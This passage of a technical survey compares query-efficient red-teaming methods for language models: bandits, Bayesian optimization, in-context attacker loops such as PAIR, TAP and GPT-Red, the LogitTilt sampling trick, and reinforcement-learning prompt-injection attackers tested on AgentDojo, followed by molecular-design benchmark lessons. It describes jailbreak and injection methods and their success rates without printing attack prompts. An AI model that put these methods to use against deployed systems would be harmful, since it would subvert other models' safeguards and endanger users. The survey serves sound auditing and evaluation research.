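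Zymet and colleagues also report a 93.4% success rate against Llama-3-70B on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, compared with 67.2% for the best earlier method. This comparison is weaker evidence because the figures for the other methods came from another paper, and the bandit had up to 150 attempts at each request after its 10,000 training trials, so it may have used as many as 70,000 queries in total. The comparison also left out random pairs, which would almost always succeed within 150 attempts if they had an 8.8% chance of success per attempt on every request.

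Bandit algorithms use queries to learn which options work, so they need a large enough query budget. *Red-Bandit* (2025), which chooses among attack styles, outperformed another method only when the budget allowed enough exploration.

### Tests on newer models

Researchers still use Gaussian processes to attack language models. *Chatter Attack* (2026) combines a Gaussian process with expected improvement to find text that makes a model waste computing resources.

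*ProEval* provides better evidence on ordinary failures, with far fewer evaluations. Huang and colleagues searched for questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answers wrongly, in ten runs of 100 evaluations each. In some versions of the search, the surrogate model picked questions from a pool. In others, it picked questions likely to cause failures, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote a new, harder question based on them.

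| Source of questions | Failures, general reasoning | Failures, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from a pool | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Surrogate model's choice from the pool | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| New questions, no examples | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| New questions based on random examples | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| New questions based on the surrogate model's examples | 40.3% | 27.7% |

The last two rows isolate the surrogate model's contribution, because the language model had the same instructions in both and only the choice of examples differed. With GPT-5 as the target, questions based on the surrogate model's examples also caused more failures than new questions written without examples (15.4% compared with 5.1% in general reasoning, and 20.5% compared with 3.2% in mathematics). But the pool questions that the surrogate model chose were more similar to each other than randomly chosen ones. A version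 that pushed the language model toward new topics had a failure rate of 26–33% in general reasoning on Gemini 2.5 Flash, about the same as writing questions without examples.

The surrogate model can also start with results from similar models, since a new target may fail on questions that several of them got wrong. It is less clear whether this helps find failures. When Huang and colleagues tuned the embeddings on other models' results, the success rates for choosing from the pool were slightly lower, at 46% and 28%.

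A Gaussian process also assumes that scores vary continuously, whereas these experiments scored each answer as right or wrong. Huang and colleagues accepted the mismatch because assuming continuous scores keeps the calculations exact. A version designed for right-or-wrong scores often gave worse estimates of the overall error rate.

With very few evaluations, the surrogate model can't learn which of a raw embedding's many dimensions matter. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to read past prompts and their scores and name a few features that might explain the scores. For objections, these might be how much authority the user claims and how specific the false source is. The language model rates every past prompt from 0 to 1 on each feature, and a Gaussian process models how the ratings relate to the scores. Bayesian optimization then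 selects a promising combination of ratings, and the language model writes a prompt to match.

Lin and colleagues used this to improve system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, for Llama 3.1 8B on ten tasks. Compared with four other methods in which a language model writes the prompts, it was best or statistically tied for best on every task, with 30 evaluations per run. Choosing the ratings at random instead of with Bayesian optimization caused one of the largest drops in performance. Because the aim was to improve prompts, the results don't show how many failures the method would find. Each evaluation also runs the target on 250 or 500 questions, so 30 evaluations take 7,500 to 15,000 queries.

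## Language models that propose the next attempt from past results

Lin and colleagues used a language model to interpret past results and a Gaussian process to choose what to try next. A simpler method uses the language model for both. The model reads the earlier attempts, the target's replies and the scores, reasons about what might work better, and writes the next input. Everything it learns about the target during the search has to fit in its context.

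### The loop

Suppose the target has correctly named the winner of a tennis tournament, and the attacker objects that several sources disagree. The target stands by its answer but adds that it would trust an official source. The attempt scores 0, and a GRPO attacker would learn nothing from a group of attempts that all score 0. But a language model that reads the reply can cite an official website in the next conversation.

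The natural baseline is *best-of-N* sampling, in which the same language model writes N objections from the same instructions without seeing any results, and the auditor keeps the best one. The blind-sampling formula gives its chance of at least one success. In a sequential search, the probability p that an objection works can change from one attempt to the next, so the chance becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N).

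Suppose a sequential attacker and best-of-N both start with a 2% chance of success per try, and each failed attempt that the sequential attacker reads raises its chance by half a percentage point. After two tries, both have about a 4% chance of at least one success. After ten tries, the sequential attacker has a 35% chance and best-of-N has 18%. After twenty, they have 76% and 33%. The sequential attacker can also do worse than best-of-N if its early attempts lead it to a tactic that doesn't work on this target. It is also slower, because best-of-N can send all its queries at once.

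PAIR, the prompt-rewriting method that Munshi and colleagues tested, is a loop of this kind. TAP turns the loop into a tree search by writing several versions of each promising attempt and dropping the weakest. *TrailBlazer* (2026) describes this as a way to improve query efficiency. Branching protects the search against a bad early choice but leaves fewer queries for each branch. In Munshi and colleagues' tests, TAP did slightly worse than PAIR.

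PAIR and TAP query the target on a fixed schedule, but an agent can decide when to query. It might draft and discard five objections before sending one, or write a short program that produces many variants.

### Sequential queries in GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, which are texts that make a model follow instructions it should ignore. The paper also reports a test of how much an attacker with fixed weights gains from querying in sequence. In this test, the attacker was an internal "helpful-only" model, which lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and the target was a GPT-5 series model. In each case, a high-priority message gave the target a rule, such as never to output a certain word, and the attacker wrote a lower-priority message to try to make the target break it.

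Wallace and colleagues compared two versions of an attacker. One made independent attempts, while the other could send drafts to the target, read the results and revise. With the same number of calls to the target, the version that could revise succeeded at least once in a larger share of test cases, and its lead grew as the number of calls increased. The paper plots these results but doesn't state the percentages.

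Both versions used the same language model, so the sequential attacker's lead can't come from better knowledge of existing attacks. But the tool that sent the attacker's drafts to the target also returned comments from judge models and the target's probabilities for its own words. An auditor who sees only the target's replies might gain less from working sequentially.

An agent can also design its queries to return as much information as possible. In one example, the trained GPT-Red had to extract a secret PIN, and it learned to narrow down the possible values instead of guessing them one at a time. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so guessing takes about 5,000 tries on average, while questions that halve the remaining range find the PIN in at most 14. Most failures don't have this structure, but a failed attempt can still help if it rules out other attempts too.

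In the best-known result from this work, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its trained attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a prompt-injection contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-5.5 without special training did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could query the target. GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 with the same number of calls. However, GPT-Red's training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models, so the 84% doesn't show what in-context search can do alone.

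*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) reports that a target model could accurately diagnose why an attack on it had failed, but would not use the diagnosis to write a stronger attack. If an auditor uses such a model as the attacker, a low success rate may partly reflect the attacker's reluctance rather than the target's resistance. This is less of a problem for harmless tasks, such as objecting to a correct answer.

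### Bloom and BLOOM-WILT

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source auditing tool that starts from a description of a behavior. A language model analyzes the behavior, generates varied scenarios, converses with the target in each one, and scores the transcripts from 0 to 10. Bloom doesn't adapt its questions to earlier scores, so it can need many samples to find rare behaviors.

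*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) adds two components to the conversation stage, one of which is an in-context search called G-PAIR. G-PAIR holds several conversations per scenario, reads some of the earlier transcripts and their scores, and writes a new opening message and a strategy for the rest of the conversation. It needs only the target's replies.

The other component, LogitTilt, changes how the target's reply is sampled. Let p(w) be the probability that the target's next token is w, and q(w) the probability if the same model had instructions to show the behavior. LogitTilt samples tokens in proportion to

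p(w) · q(w)^β,

where β sets the strength of the push and β = 0 gives ordinary replies. Suppose the target begins its reply with an apology 2% of the time and otherwise stands by its answer, while the instructed version apologizes 90% of the time. With β = 1 the chance of an apology rises to 16%, and with β = 2 to 62%. LogitTilt also excludes tokens that the unmodified target would almost never choose.

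This requires the target's full probabilities for the next token and control over which token comes next. It doesn't need weights or gradients, but it won't work through a service that returns only text.

In the main experiment, the methods tried to make the small open model Qwen3.5-4B encourage self-harm. Each method had 100 three-turn scenarios, and all except the single-conversation version had the same computing time. The scores are averages of the judge's ratings, converted to percentages, so they are not success rates.

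| Method | Access to the target | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom, one conversation per scenario | Replies | 23.5% |
| Bloom, best of several conversations | Replies | 51.0% |
| G-PAIR | Replies | 66.2% |
| LogitTilt | Replies and token probabilities | 99.5% |
| Both components | Replies and token probabilities | 100% |

For a strict black-box auditor, the relevant gain is the 15 points from reading past results, which raised the score from 51.0% to 66.2%. This gain is about three times its uncertainty. More than half of the improvement over a single conversation, which scored 23.5%, came from trying several times and keeping the best result, so comparing 66.2% only with 23.5% would greatly overstate the value of the feedback.

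Skapars and Manino also used single replies to the same messages to measure how many ordinary Bloom samples it takes to match one LogitTilt sample. Across six combinations of model and behavior, the number ranged from 11 to 898 (for self-harm), with a median of 48.5. The reduction in compute is smaller, perhaps half as large, because LogitTilt calculates two sets of probabilities for every token.

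LogitTilt finds rare replies to ordinary messages, whereas most methods in this report look for messages that make a failure likely. Measured by average token probability, the replies it found were at least as probable under the unmodified target as Bloom's. A developer could use them as examples of what the model might say, but they don't identify an input that reliably causes the failure.

The choice of method also affected which models looked safe. Qwen3.5-4B scored more than 30 points better than Llama-3.2-3B under plain Bloom on three of the behaviors, including dangerous medical advice, but the two models looked equally unsafe once both components were added. All four targets had only 3 to 5 billion parameters, so the size of the gains may not carry over to larger models.

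### Searching over programs

*AutoRISE* gives a language model a larger space to search. A coding agent edits a program that writes attacks. A second program, which the agent can't change, runs the first for 300 seconds and gives it a score that combines the success rate with measures of variety and coverage. The agent also sees which techniques worked on which targets and the judges' reasons for their decisions. It keeps an edit if the score rises, reverts it otherwise, and records its observations in a notes file.

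One of the two search runs cost $41 and found 579 successful attacks against four mid-level models, or about 7 cents each. The other cost $75 and found 258 against two stronger models, or about 29 cents each. Against the stronger models, the starting techniques succeeded only 1–2% of the time. The agent made little progress for a long time before it built techniques that worked, so an auditor with a smaller budget would have stopped with very few successful attacks.

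To find out how much the larger search space contributed, the researchers ran three versions of the agent against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles each. They report the average success rate in the later cycles:

| What the agent could change | Success rate in later cycles |
|---|---|
| Numerical settings only | 46% |
| Settings and new templates | 64% |
| The whole program | 79% |

In the middle version, each new template brought fresh attacks for only one or two cycles. The unrestricted agent could also combine techniques and choose different ones for different kinds of request. The ordering is plausible, but it comes from one target and apparently a single run of each version. The cycles also had equal time limits instead of equal numbers of queries, so the result doesn't directly measure sample efficiency.

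Some of the agent's feedback was also due to chance. Attacks that had worked once worked again only about 29% of the time on GPT-5.4 and about 43% of the time on o4-mini, so even an agent that reasons carefully about why one attempt succeeded may be explaining a random event.

### Few queries, many tokens

A language model that reasons at length before each attempt can need fewer queries to the target, but the reasoning takes extra compute. Xing and colleagues measured both effects in Learning to Coordinate, a system in which several language-model agents work together on each harmful request. After each attempt, a separate model called the controller can rewrite the agents' instructions, change which agent passes information to which, or leave both unchanged. The controller learned to do this from earlier runs, and its weights stay fixed during the test.

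The table gives averages per test run for one attacker-target pair. EvoSynth evolves attack programs. The last column shows the tokens each method used in development before the test.

| Method | Success rate | Queries to the target | Tokens (millions) | Development tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 68.5% | 18.4 | 2.45 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 76.2% | 15.6 | 4.10 | 4,250 |
| AgenticRed | 82.5% | 11.5 | 5.60 | 18,500 |
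| EvoSynth | 83.1% | 10.8 | 5.20 | 15,200 |
| Learning to Coordinate | 84.5% | 7.6 | 3.35 | 12,400 |

PAIR made the most queries but used the fewest tokens. Learning to Coordinate made the fewest queries, and the target accounted for only 0.11 million of its 3.35 million tokens. Its main advantage over EvoSynth is that it used 36% fewer tokens, since their success rates were about the same.

Adjusted for success rate, PAIR used about 3.6 million tokens and 27 queries per success, and Learning to Coordinate used about 4.0 million tokens and 9 queries. If tokens cost $1 per million, Learning to Coordinate would cost about 39 cents more in tokens per success but save 18 queries. It would therefore be cheaper overall if each query carried a further cost of more than about 2 cents. This comparison excludes development, which used as many tokens as about 3,700 test runs.

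The information given to the controller also affects token use. A judge's verdict shows that an attempt failed, but not which agent made the mistake. When Xing and colleagues gave the controller only the target's replies and the judge's verdicts, without records of what each agent had received and written, token use rose to 4.40 million and the success rate fell to 81.5%.

Long searches bring a further cost. Suppose each attempt and its reply add L tokens to the context, and the attacker rereads everything before each new attempt. Over N attempts it reads

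L · N(N − 1)/2

tokens of history. With L = 1,000, this is 190,000 tokens for 20 attempts but about 20 million for 200. Storing processed text for reuse makes rereading cheaper, but the history eventually outgrows the context. The attacker then has to work from summaries or a selection of past attempts, which may leave out something important.

Many of these experiments avoid the problem by restarting the search for each goal and stopping at the first success. They therefore show how quickly a method finds one failure per goal, but give little evidence of how many distinct failures it would find in a single search of 20,000 queries.

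### Memory or search?

A current language model's training data probably included text about jailbreaks and about models that give in to mistaken users. Before its first query, the model may already have learned that citing a false source often works. If it succeeds on the third attempt, the low query count may reflect what it learned in training instead of how well it searches. *AutoRISE* is an extreme case, because the agent in the main runs started with nine known techniques and had instructions that listed others.

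A language model's prior knowledge of failures is useful to an auditor who only wants to find failures. But it complicates comparisons between search methods, because it came from other people's queries, which nobody counts in the budget. It may also stop helping when developers fix the well-known failures, or when the auditor is looking for a new kind.

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether language models use feedback at all. Their models chose genes to switch off in simulated experiments, aiming to find those with a strong effect on the cell. Each run had five rounds of 128 genes. In one version the model saw the true results after each round, and in the other the researchers shuffled the results among the genes. These are the average numbers of hits for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an upper estimate of what random choice would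 find, calculated from the size of each dataset:

| Dataset | Random choice (at most) | True feedback | Shuffled feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 23 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| IFNG | 33 | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| Carnevale | 34 | 43.8 | 42.0 |
| Sanchez | 33 | 31.6 | 33.8 |
| Sanchez Down | 33 | 51.8 | 57.6 |

The model did much better than chance on three datasets, but the true results didn't help it. Judging by these figures, nearly all of its success came from prior knowledge of the genes.

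Later evidence is mixed. In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) call it an open question whether language models reliably adapt to experimental results, because recent studies have produced conflicting results. Their best system for gene experiments uses a language model for only the first three of ten rounds, then switches to a specialized model trained on more than a thousand past experiments. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) reports the lowest errors with full feedback and the highest with none. But in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), a model that received repeated feedback did no better than one that made a single recommendation (average scores of 0.590 and 0.600 in one test).

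Audits may suit in-context search better than gene experiments do, because a target's reply often includes its reason for rejecting an objection, while a gene experiment returns only a number or a label. In the GPT-Red comparison, the same attacker did better when it could read the results, which supports this. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a sequential attacker also sees its own earlier attempts and could beat best-of-N just by not repeating them.

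### Separating the two

An auditor could separate these effects by running the same attacker four times with equal query budgets:

1. It sees nothing from earlier attempts, as in best-of-N.
2. It sees its earlier attempts but no replies or scores.
3. It sees its earlier attempts with shuffled replies and scores.
4. It sees everything as it happened.

Any improvement from the first run to the second would come from avoiding repetition, and any improvement from the second to the fourth would come from feedback. The third run tests whether the attacker responds to the actual results or merely benefits from seeing example replies. The auditor has to shuffle or hide the replies along with the scores, because an apology from the target reveals that an attempt succeeded. The auditor should also shuffle replies only within one question, because a reply about tennis after an objection about geography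 would show the attacker that the replies had been shuffled.

*FGSS-BO* (2026) shuffled the results that guide one part of a language-model optimizer and compared six pairs of runs with true and shuffled feedback. True feedback gave a better final result on average and shuffled feedback gave faster early progress, but chance could explain both differences. With only six pairs, the test could easily have missed a useful benefit from true feedback.

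Researchers can also plant a failure that the attacker can't have read about. For example, they could train a target to abandon correct answers only when the user mentions a certain invented journal, then count the queries each method needs to discover this. The attacker can still use general knowledge, such as that mentioning a source can affect a model's answers, but it has to learn the specific trigger from the target. AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviors, allows similar tests.

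Planted failures may be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training. They also lose their value once descriptions of them appear in later attackers' training data, so researchers would need to keep some private and replace them regularly.

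## What comparisons at equal budgets have found

Few studies give methods from different families the same number of queries. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) comes closest, comparing reinforcement learning with evolutionary search on prompt injection.

### A matched test on prompt injection

The test uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles a user's request with tools such as email or a bank account. As it works, the agent reads text in which an outsider has planted other instructions. Each task pairs one user request with one action that the planted text is meant to trigger. A program checks whether the agent took that action, so an attack can't succeed by misleading a language-model judge.

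The attacker, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, writes a short ending for a fixed planted message. It learns by GRPO in groups of eight and starts over on each task, so its budget of 260 queries per task includes all of its training.

Successes are rare, so most groups would normally teach the attacker nothing. Chen and colleagues deal with this by adding a *comparison reward*. A second language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, reads the new ending and the best one so far, and estimates the probability that the new one is more effective. The full reward is

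R = 0.7 × (planted action taken) + 0.3 × (user's request completed) + γ × P(new ending beats the best so far),

where γ falls from 0.8 at the start to 0.1 in the second half of the budget.

The same reward could work for abandoned answers. Suppose eight objections all fail, and the comparison model gives seven of them a probability of 0.1 and the eighth, which cites a specific source, 0.9. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation about 0.26, so the eighth objection gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. These are the same advantages as in a group with one real success. γ cancels out here because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

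When every attempt fails, the attacker learns only from the comparison model's output, which is a guess because that model is given the two texts but not the target's replies to them.

For the evolutionary search, Chen and colleagues used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model to write altered copies, the same critic model and the same 260 queries. These are the shares of tasks on which each method succeeded:

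| Target | Tasks | Reinforcement learning | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 80 | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemma3-4B | 80 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 144 | 36.6% | 13.9% |

The two methods are only two tasks apart on Qwen3-4B but about 33 apart on GPT-5-nano, a gap too large to be chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gains an advantage as targets get harder. However, the tasks also changed, because the tests on the two small models drew on all four of AgentDojo's domains and the test on GPT-5-nano used only banking.

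### What the weight updates and the comparison reward added

An ablation on the same 144 banking tasks removed each component in turn:

| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without the comparison reward | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without weight updates | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

The last version just samples and keeps the best result. It succeeds on nine in ten tasks against GPT-4.1-nano, which leaves little room for any search method to do better. An auditor who tested only on that target could easily conclude that the choice of method hardly matters.

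On GPT-5-nano, weight updates alone add about 8 percentage points to plain sampling, the comparison model alone adds 2, and the two together add 19. The two probably depend on each other, since weight updates achieve little when every reward in a group is the same, and the comparison model's finer reward achieves little if the attacker's weights stay fixed.

The version without weight updates is also a simple in-context search, because the attacker can still read the best ending so far. It succeeded on 28 tasks and plain sampling on 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

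Chen and colleagues also tested a simple random search with the same reward, which keeps the best ending and replaces 30% of its tokens at random. Reinforcement learning scored 3 to 7 points higher than this search on five of the six targets and 24 points higher on the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 24-point lead needs checking, because the paper lists the same random search score, 34.04%, for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

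### How strong was the evolutionary rival?

On GPT-5-nano, evolutionary search (13.9%) scored below both plain sampling (17.4%) and random token replacement (16.0%). The differences amount to a few tasks and could be due to chance. Even so, evolutionary search did no better than plain sampling, which makes it a weak baseline, so beating it is only modest evidence for reinforcement learning.

The evolutionary method comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They did not release their code, so Chen and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description. Both versions use MAP-Elites with several separate populations, but they differ from each other, and from the reinforcement-learning attacker, in other ways:

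| Setting | Original evolutionary search | Rebuilt version | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the attempts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 1.5-billion-parameter model |
| Query limit per task | 800 | 260 | 260 |
| Reads the target's replies | Yes | No | No |
| Critic's score | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | Probability of beating the best so far |
| Settings tuned | No | No | Adjusted for the two small targets |

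The lower query limit is probably not the main handicap. Nasr and colleagues report that their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Against GPT-5 Mini without added defenses, it succeeded in 75% of scenarios, and the successful searches took a median of 58 queries. This result isn't directly comparable with the 13.9%, because GPT-5 Mini is a different model and the scenarios didn't include banking.

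The weaker mutator and the missing replies are more likely causes. A mutator has to understand its past attempts by reading them, whereas a small model can improve through training even if it reasons poorly about them. So giving both methods the same small model probably favors reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues expect a larger model to help both methods, but their experiments don't show which would improve more.

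Chen and colleagues withheld the target's replies because an outsider who plants text in an email usually can't see what the agent writes back. A black-box auditor can see the replies, so the original method is closer to an audit in this respect. The matched test shows that reinforcement learning can do better with a small attacker, 260 queries and no access to replies, but not that an auditor with a strong mutator should prefer it.

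Nasr and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, but never on the same defense as evolutionary search. For each of twelve defenses, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work. They compared their evolutionary search with human participants on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, but up to about 500 people tried each one, so the human figure reflects the best of many people's attempts. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

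### A policy trained in advance

The attackers in the matched test start from scratch on each task. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), RL-Hammer instead trains one attacker on many prompt-injection tasks and then applies it to new ones.

RL-Hammer trains against a hard target and an easy one together to avoid groups in which every attempt fails. An attempt's reward is the share of targets it succeeds against, so it gets partial reward for succeeding against only the easy one. An attacker trained only against the small model Llama-3.1-8B had a 0% success rate on GPT-4o, while one trained against both models reached 98%. This method requires no access to the target's weights, unlike the curriculum of Burzyński and colleagues.

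The method needs a lot of queries. With 310 training tasks, eight attempts per task and 40 passes over the data, the published settings imply

310 × 8 × 40 = 99,200

attempts, each sent to both targets. Wen and colleagues name the number of queries as a limitation.

Chen and colleagues trained RL-Hammer on 114 banking tasks with 3,900 queries, about 4% of that number. For their own method, they reused, without changes, endings learned on five banking tasks with at most 260 queries each. Both methods trained against GPT-5-nano. The table shows average success rates on eight tasks from all four domains.

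| Target | Reused endings | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 10.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.8% | 0.0% |

RL-Hammer did better than the reused endings on GPT-5-nano, the model both methods had trained against. Its 25% there came from two of the eight tasks, both banking tasks like those in its training set. The reused endings did better on the other four targets.

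The budgets in this comparison are hard to determine. Five tasks at 260 queries each total 1,300 queries, a third of what RL-Hammer received. But Chen and colleagues chose those five tasks because training had worked best on them. If they chose from all 144 banking tasks, making that choice could have taken up to 37,440 queries. RL-Hammer might have done much better with as many queries as its developers used.

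RL-Hammer also tends to settle on one pattern for every task, and rewarding variety did not fix this. When Wen and colleagues penalized overlap in wording, the average BLEU score fell from 0.56 to 0.02, but the attacker mostly changed letter case and phrasing. When they rewarded differences in embeddings, the attacker put an unrelated question in front of the same request.

### Updating weights or reading past attempts

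*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with in-context search on harmful requests from HarmBench. Every method had 120 attempts per request and an attacker with about 7 billion parameters. The Red-TTT method updates the attacker's weights between rounds of attempts and resets them for each new request. The table averages twelve combinations of target and attack set-up.

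| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| PAIR | 13.8% |
| TAP | 14.7% |
| Best-of-N | 55.9% |
| Red-TTT | 72.4% |

Red-TTT beat best-of-N in all twelve combinations, by 9 to 23 points. In the one combination where Hu and colleagues tested larger samples, best-of-N needed about 17 times as many attempts to match Red-TTT. The classifier that guided the attacker also helped score the results, but rescoring part of the results with a second judge gave the same ranking of methods.

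Ordinary GRPO brought almost no benefit in this test. In the combination used for ablations, it succeeded on 50% of requests, compared with 49% for best-of-N and 66% for Red-TTT. GRPO rewards every attempt that scores above average, although one success per request is enough. Red-TTT concentrates on the best attempts by using the advantage

Aᵢ = exp(βrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βrⱼ) − 1/n,

where n is the number of attempts in the update and β sets how strongly it favors high scores. Suppose four of eight attempts score 0, three score 1 and one scores 2. Under GRPO, the three middling attempts get +0.54 each and the best gets +1.98. Under the new rule with β = 3, the middling attempts get −0.08 and the best gets +0.74, so only the best becomes more likely.

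Red-TTT also trains again on a few of its best earlier attempts. Changing any one of the tested settings reduced the success rate to between 46% and 56%. An auditor with a different kind of target might therefore need extra queries to find settings that work.

The low scores for PAIR and TAP are harder to interpret. In one set-up against Llama-3-8B, TAP succeeded on 7.0% of requests with 120 attempts, while a single attempt without search succeeded on 7.5%. This would be surprising if a success on any of the 120 attempts counted, so the scoring may have covered only part of what TAP produced.

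TAP did far better in *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), with an average success rate of 72.6% on five open models using ten queries per request. The requests and most of the targets were different, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a method's implementation can matter more than its family. The paper's own in-context method, which gives the attacker more detailed feedback from the judge, averaged 84.4% with ten queries and 86.8% with 40. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a harder target, its success rate rose from 14% with five queries to 31% with 40, while TAP reached 25% with 40.

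In the GPT-Red comparison, an attacker that read the results of its earlier attempts beat independent attempts, while Hu and colleagues found the opposite. The attacker's size may explain the difference. Reading past attempts brought no clear gain for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and did worse than best-of-N with a 7-billion-parameter model, but it helped a much stronger OpenAI model. The three experiments differ in too many other ways to establish whether size is the cause.

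### Which families have met

No study appears to have run all four families on the same tasks with the same budget. The table lists the pairs that researchers have compared when searching for failures.

| Pair | Test at equal budgets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search | Chen and colleagues, 260 queries per task | Level on two small targets, reinforcement learning ahead on a harder one |
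| Reinforcement learning and in-context search | Hu and colleagues, 120 attempts per request | Reinforcement learning ahead, with a small attacker |
| Evolutionary search and in-context search | Munshi and colleagues, 15,000 queries | Evolutionary search ahead on two targets, no failures on a third |
| Bayesian optimization and reinforcement learning | None found | Unknown |
| Bayesian optimization and evolutionary search | None found | Unknown |
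| Bayesian optimization and in-context search | None found | Unknown |

None of the direct comparisons include Bayesian optimization. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* and Zymet and colleagues tested it, or a closely related method, at equal budgets only against simple baselines such as random choice. Lin and colleagues came closest to comparing it with in-context search, but they were improving prompts rather than looking for failures.

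A comparison with unequal budgets can still be informative if the method with the smaller budget does better. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) used a genetic search with a median of 720 evaluations per behavior, and a language model that rewrote its own attempts with 24. The paper points out that the smaller budget might explain why the language model did worse on a given result, but not why it did better.

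Most of these tests count the goals on which a method succeeded at least once, so a method can get credit for the same weakness many times. Chen and colleagues found a single nonsensical ending that worked on 70 of 949 tasks against Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they suspect it came from examples in the attacker's instructions. Only Munshi and colleagues counted types of failure, and they used a grid that favors evolutionary search.

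## What molecular design learned from benchmarking under a query limit

Chemists who design drugs face a search problem much like an auditor's. There may be as many as 10⁶⁰ drug-like molecules, and testing even one in a laboratory or an accurate simulation is expensive. Chemists call the function that scores a candidate molecule the *oracle*. It corresponds to the target model and the judge combined.

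Molecular design and the search for model failures use the same families of methods. REINVENT uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network to generate molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text. Graph GA is a genetic algorithm that edits and recombines molecules, and GP BO adds a Gaussian process to Graph GA to choose which molecules to test. More recently, researchers have used language models to propose molecules based on earlier results.

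The parallel with auditing AI models is inexact because benchmark oracles in chemistry are mostly quick programs that always give the same molecule the same graded score, while an auditor often gets only a noisy "failure" or "no failure" result.

### GuacaMol and the uncounted queries

Brown, Fiscato and colleagues (2018) created the benchmark *GuacaMol* because developers were testing new methods on different tasks and seldom comparing them with older algorithms. It has 20 design tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. In one, the search must rediscover the painkiller celecoxib using only scores of each candidate's similarity to it. Other tasks are to find molecules with a given chemical formula or a combination of properties. Graph GA had the highest total (17.98 out of 20), ahead of a neural network that generated SMILES strings (17.34). Picking the best molecules from a database of known compounds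 scored 12.14.

The software recorded how often each method called the oracle, but the number of calls didn't affect the score, so a method could improve its total just by searching for longer. In *Guiding Deep Molecular Optimization with Genetic Exploration*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2020) combined a neural network with a genetic algorithm and reported the highest score on 19 of the 20 tasks. Their settings imply

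200 steps × 2 × 8,192 molecules = 3,276,800

candidates per task, although some were invalid and never reached the oracle. It is hard to know how well the method would have done with a few thousand.

In *Sample Efficiency Matters*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2022) point out that many papers did not report how many oracle calls they made, even though the number varied by orders of magnitude. Some papers used only trivial tasks or tasks their authors had invented, and many methods gave noticeably different results from one run to the next.

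### The PMO benchmark and its score

Gao and colleagues built the practical molecular optimization (PMO) benchmark to fix these problems. They tested 25 methods on 23 tasks, 19 of them from GuacaMol, with a limit of 10,000 oracle calls. They ran each method five times per task, for a total of 2,875 runs. Methods that needed a collection of known molecules all used the same one, which had about 250,000 entries. Calls used to train a surrogate model counted toward the limit.

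They also retuned most methods' settings, using three runs on each of two tasks. The query limit applied to each run separately, so the calls used for tuning were additional to it.

PMO's score combines quality and speed. Let s(n) be the average score of the ten best molecules found in the first n calls. With a budget of N calls, the score on a task is

(1/N) · Σₙ s(n), summed from n = 1 to N.

This is the area under the discovery curve, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

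Suppose method A's ten best molecules reach an average of 0.6 at call 1,000 and never improve, while method B's reach 0.8 at call 6,000. Before those points, both averages are zero. With 10,000 calls, A scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and B scores 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so A wins even though B ends with better molecules. B scores higher only if

0.8(N − 6,000) > 0.6(N − 1,000),

which means a budget of more than 21,000 calls. A chemist who might have to stop early should prefer A. One who will certainly use all 10,000 calls should prefer B, and the final average is a better guide for that chemist than the area.

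PMO scores at different budgets are not directly comparable, because the budget affects the score even when the search stays the same. In *Sample Efficient Generative Optimization for Molecular Design* (2026), a method called SEGO proposes molecules for only 100 calls, and its final average is held constant for the rest of the budget. Its total over the 23 tasks is 8.67 with a budget of 100, 11.16 with 1,000 and 11.41 with 10,000, all from the same 100 molecules.

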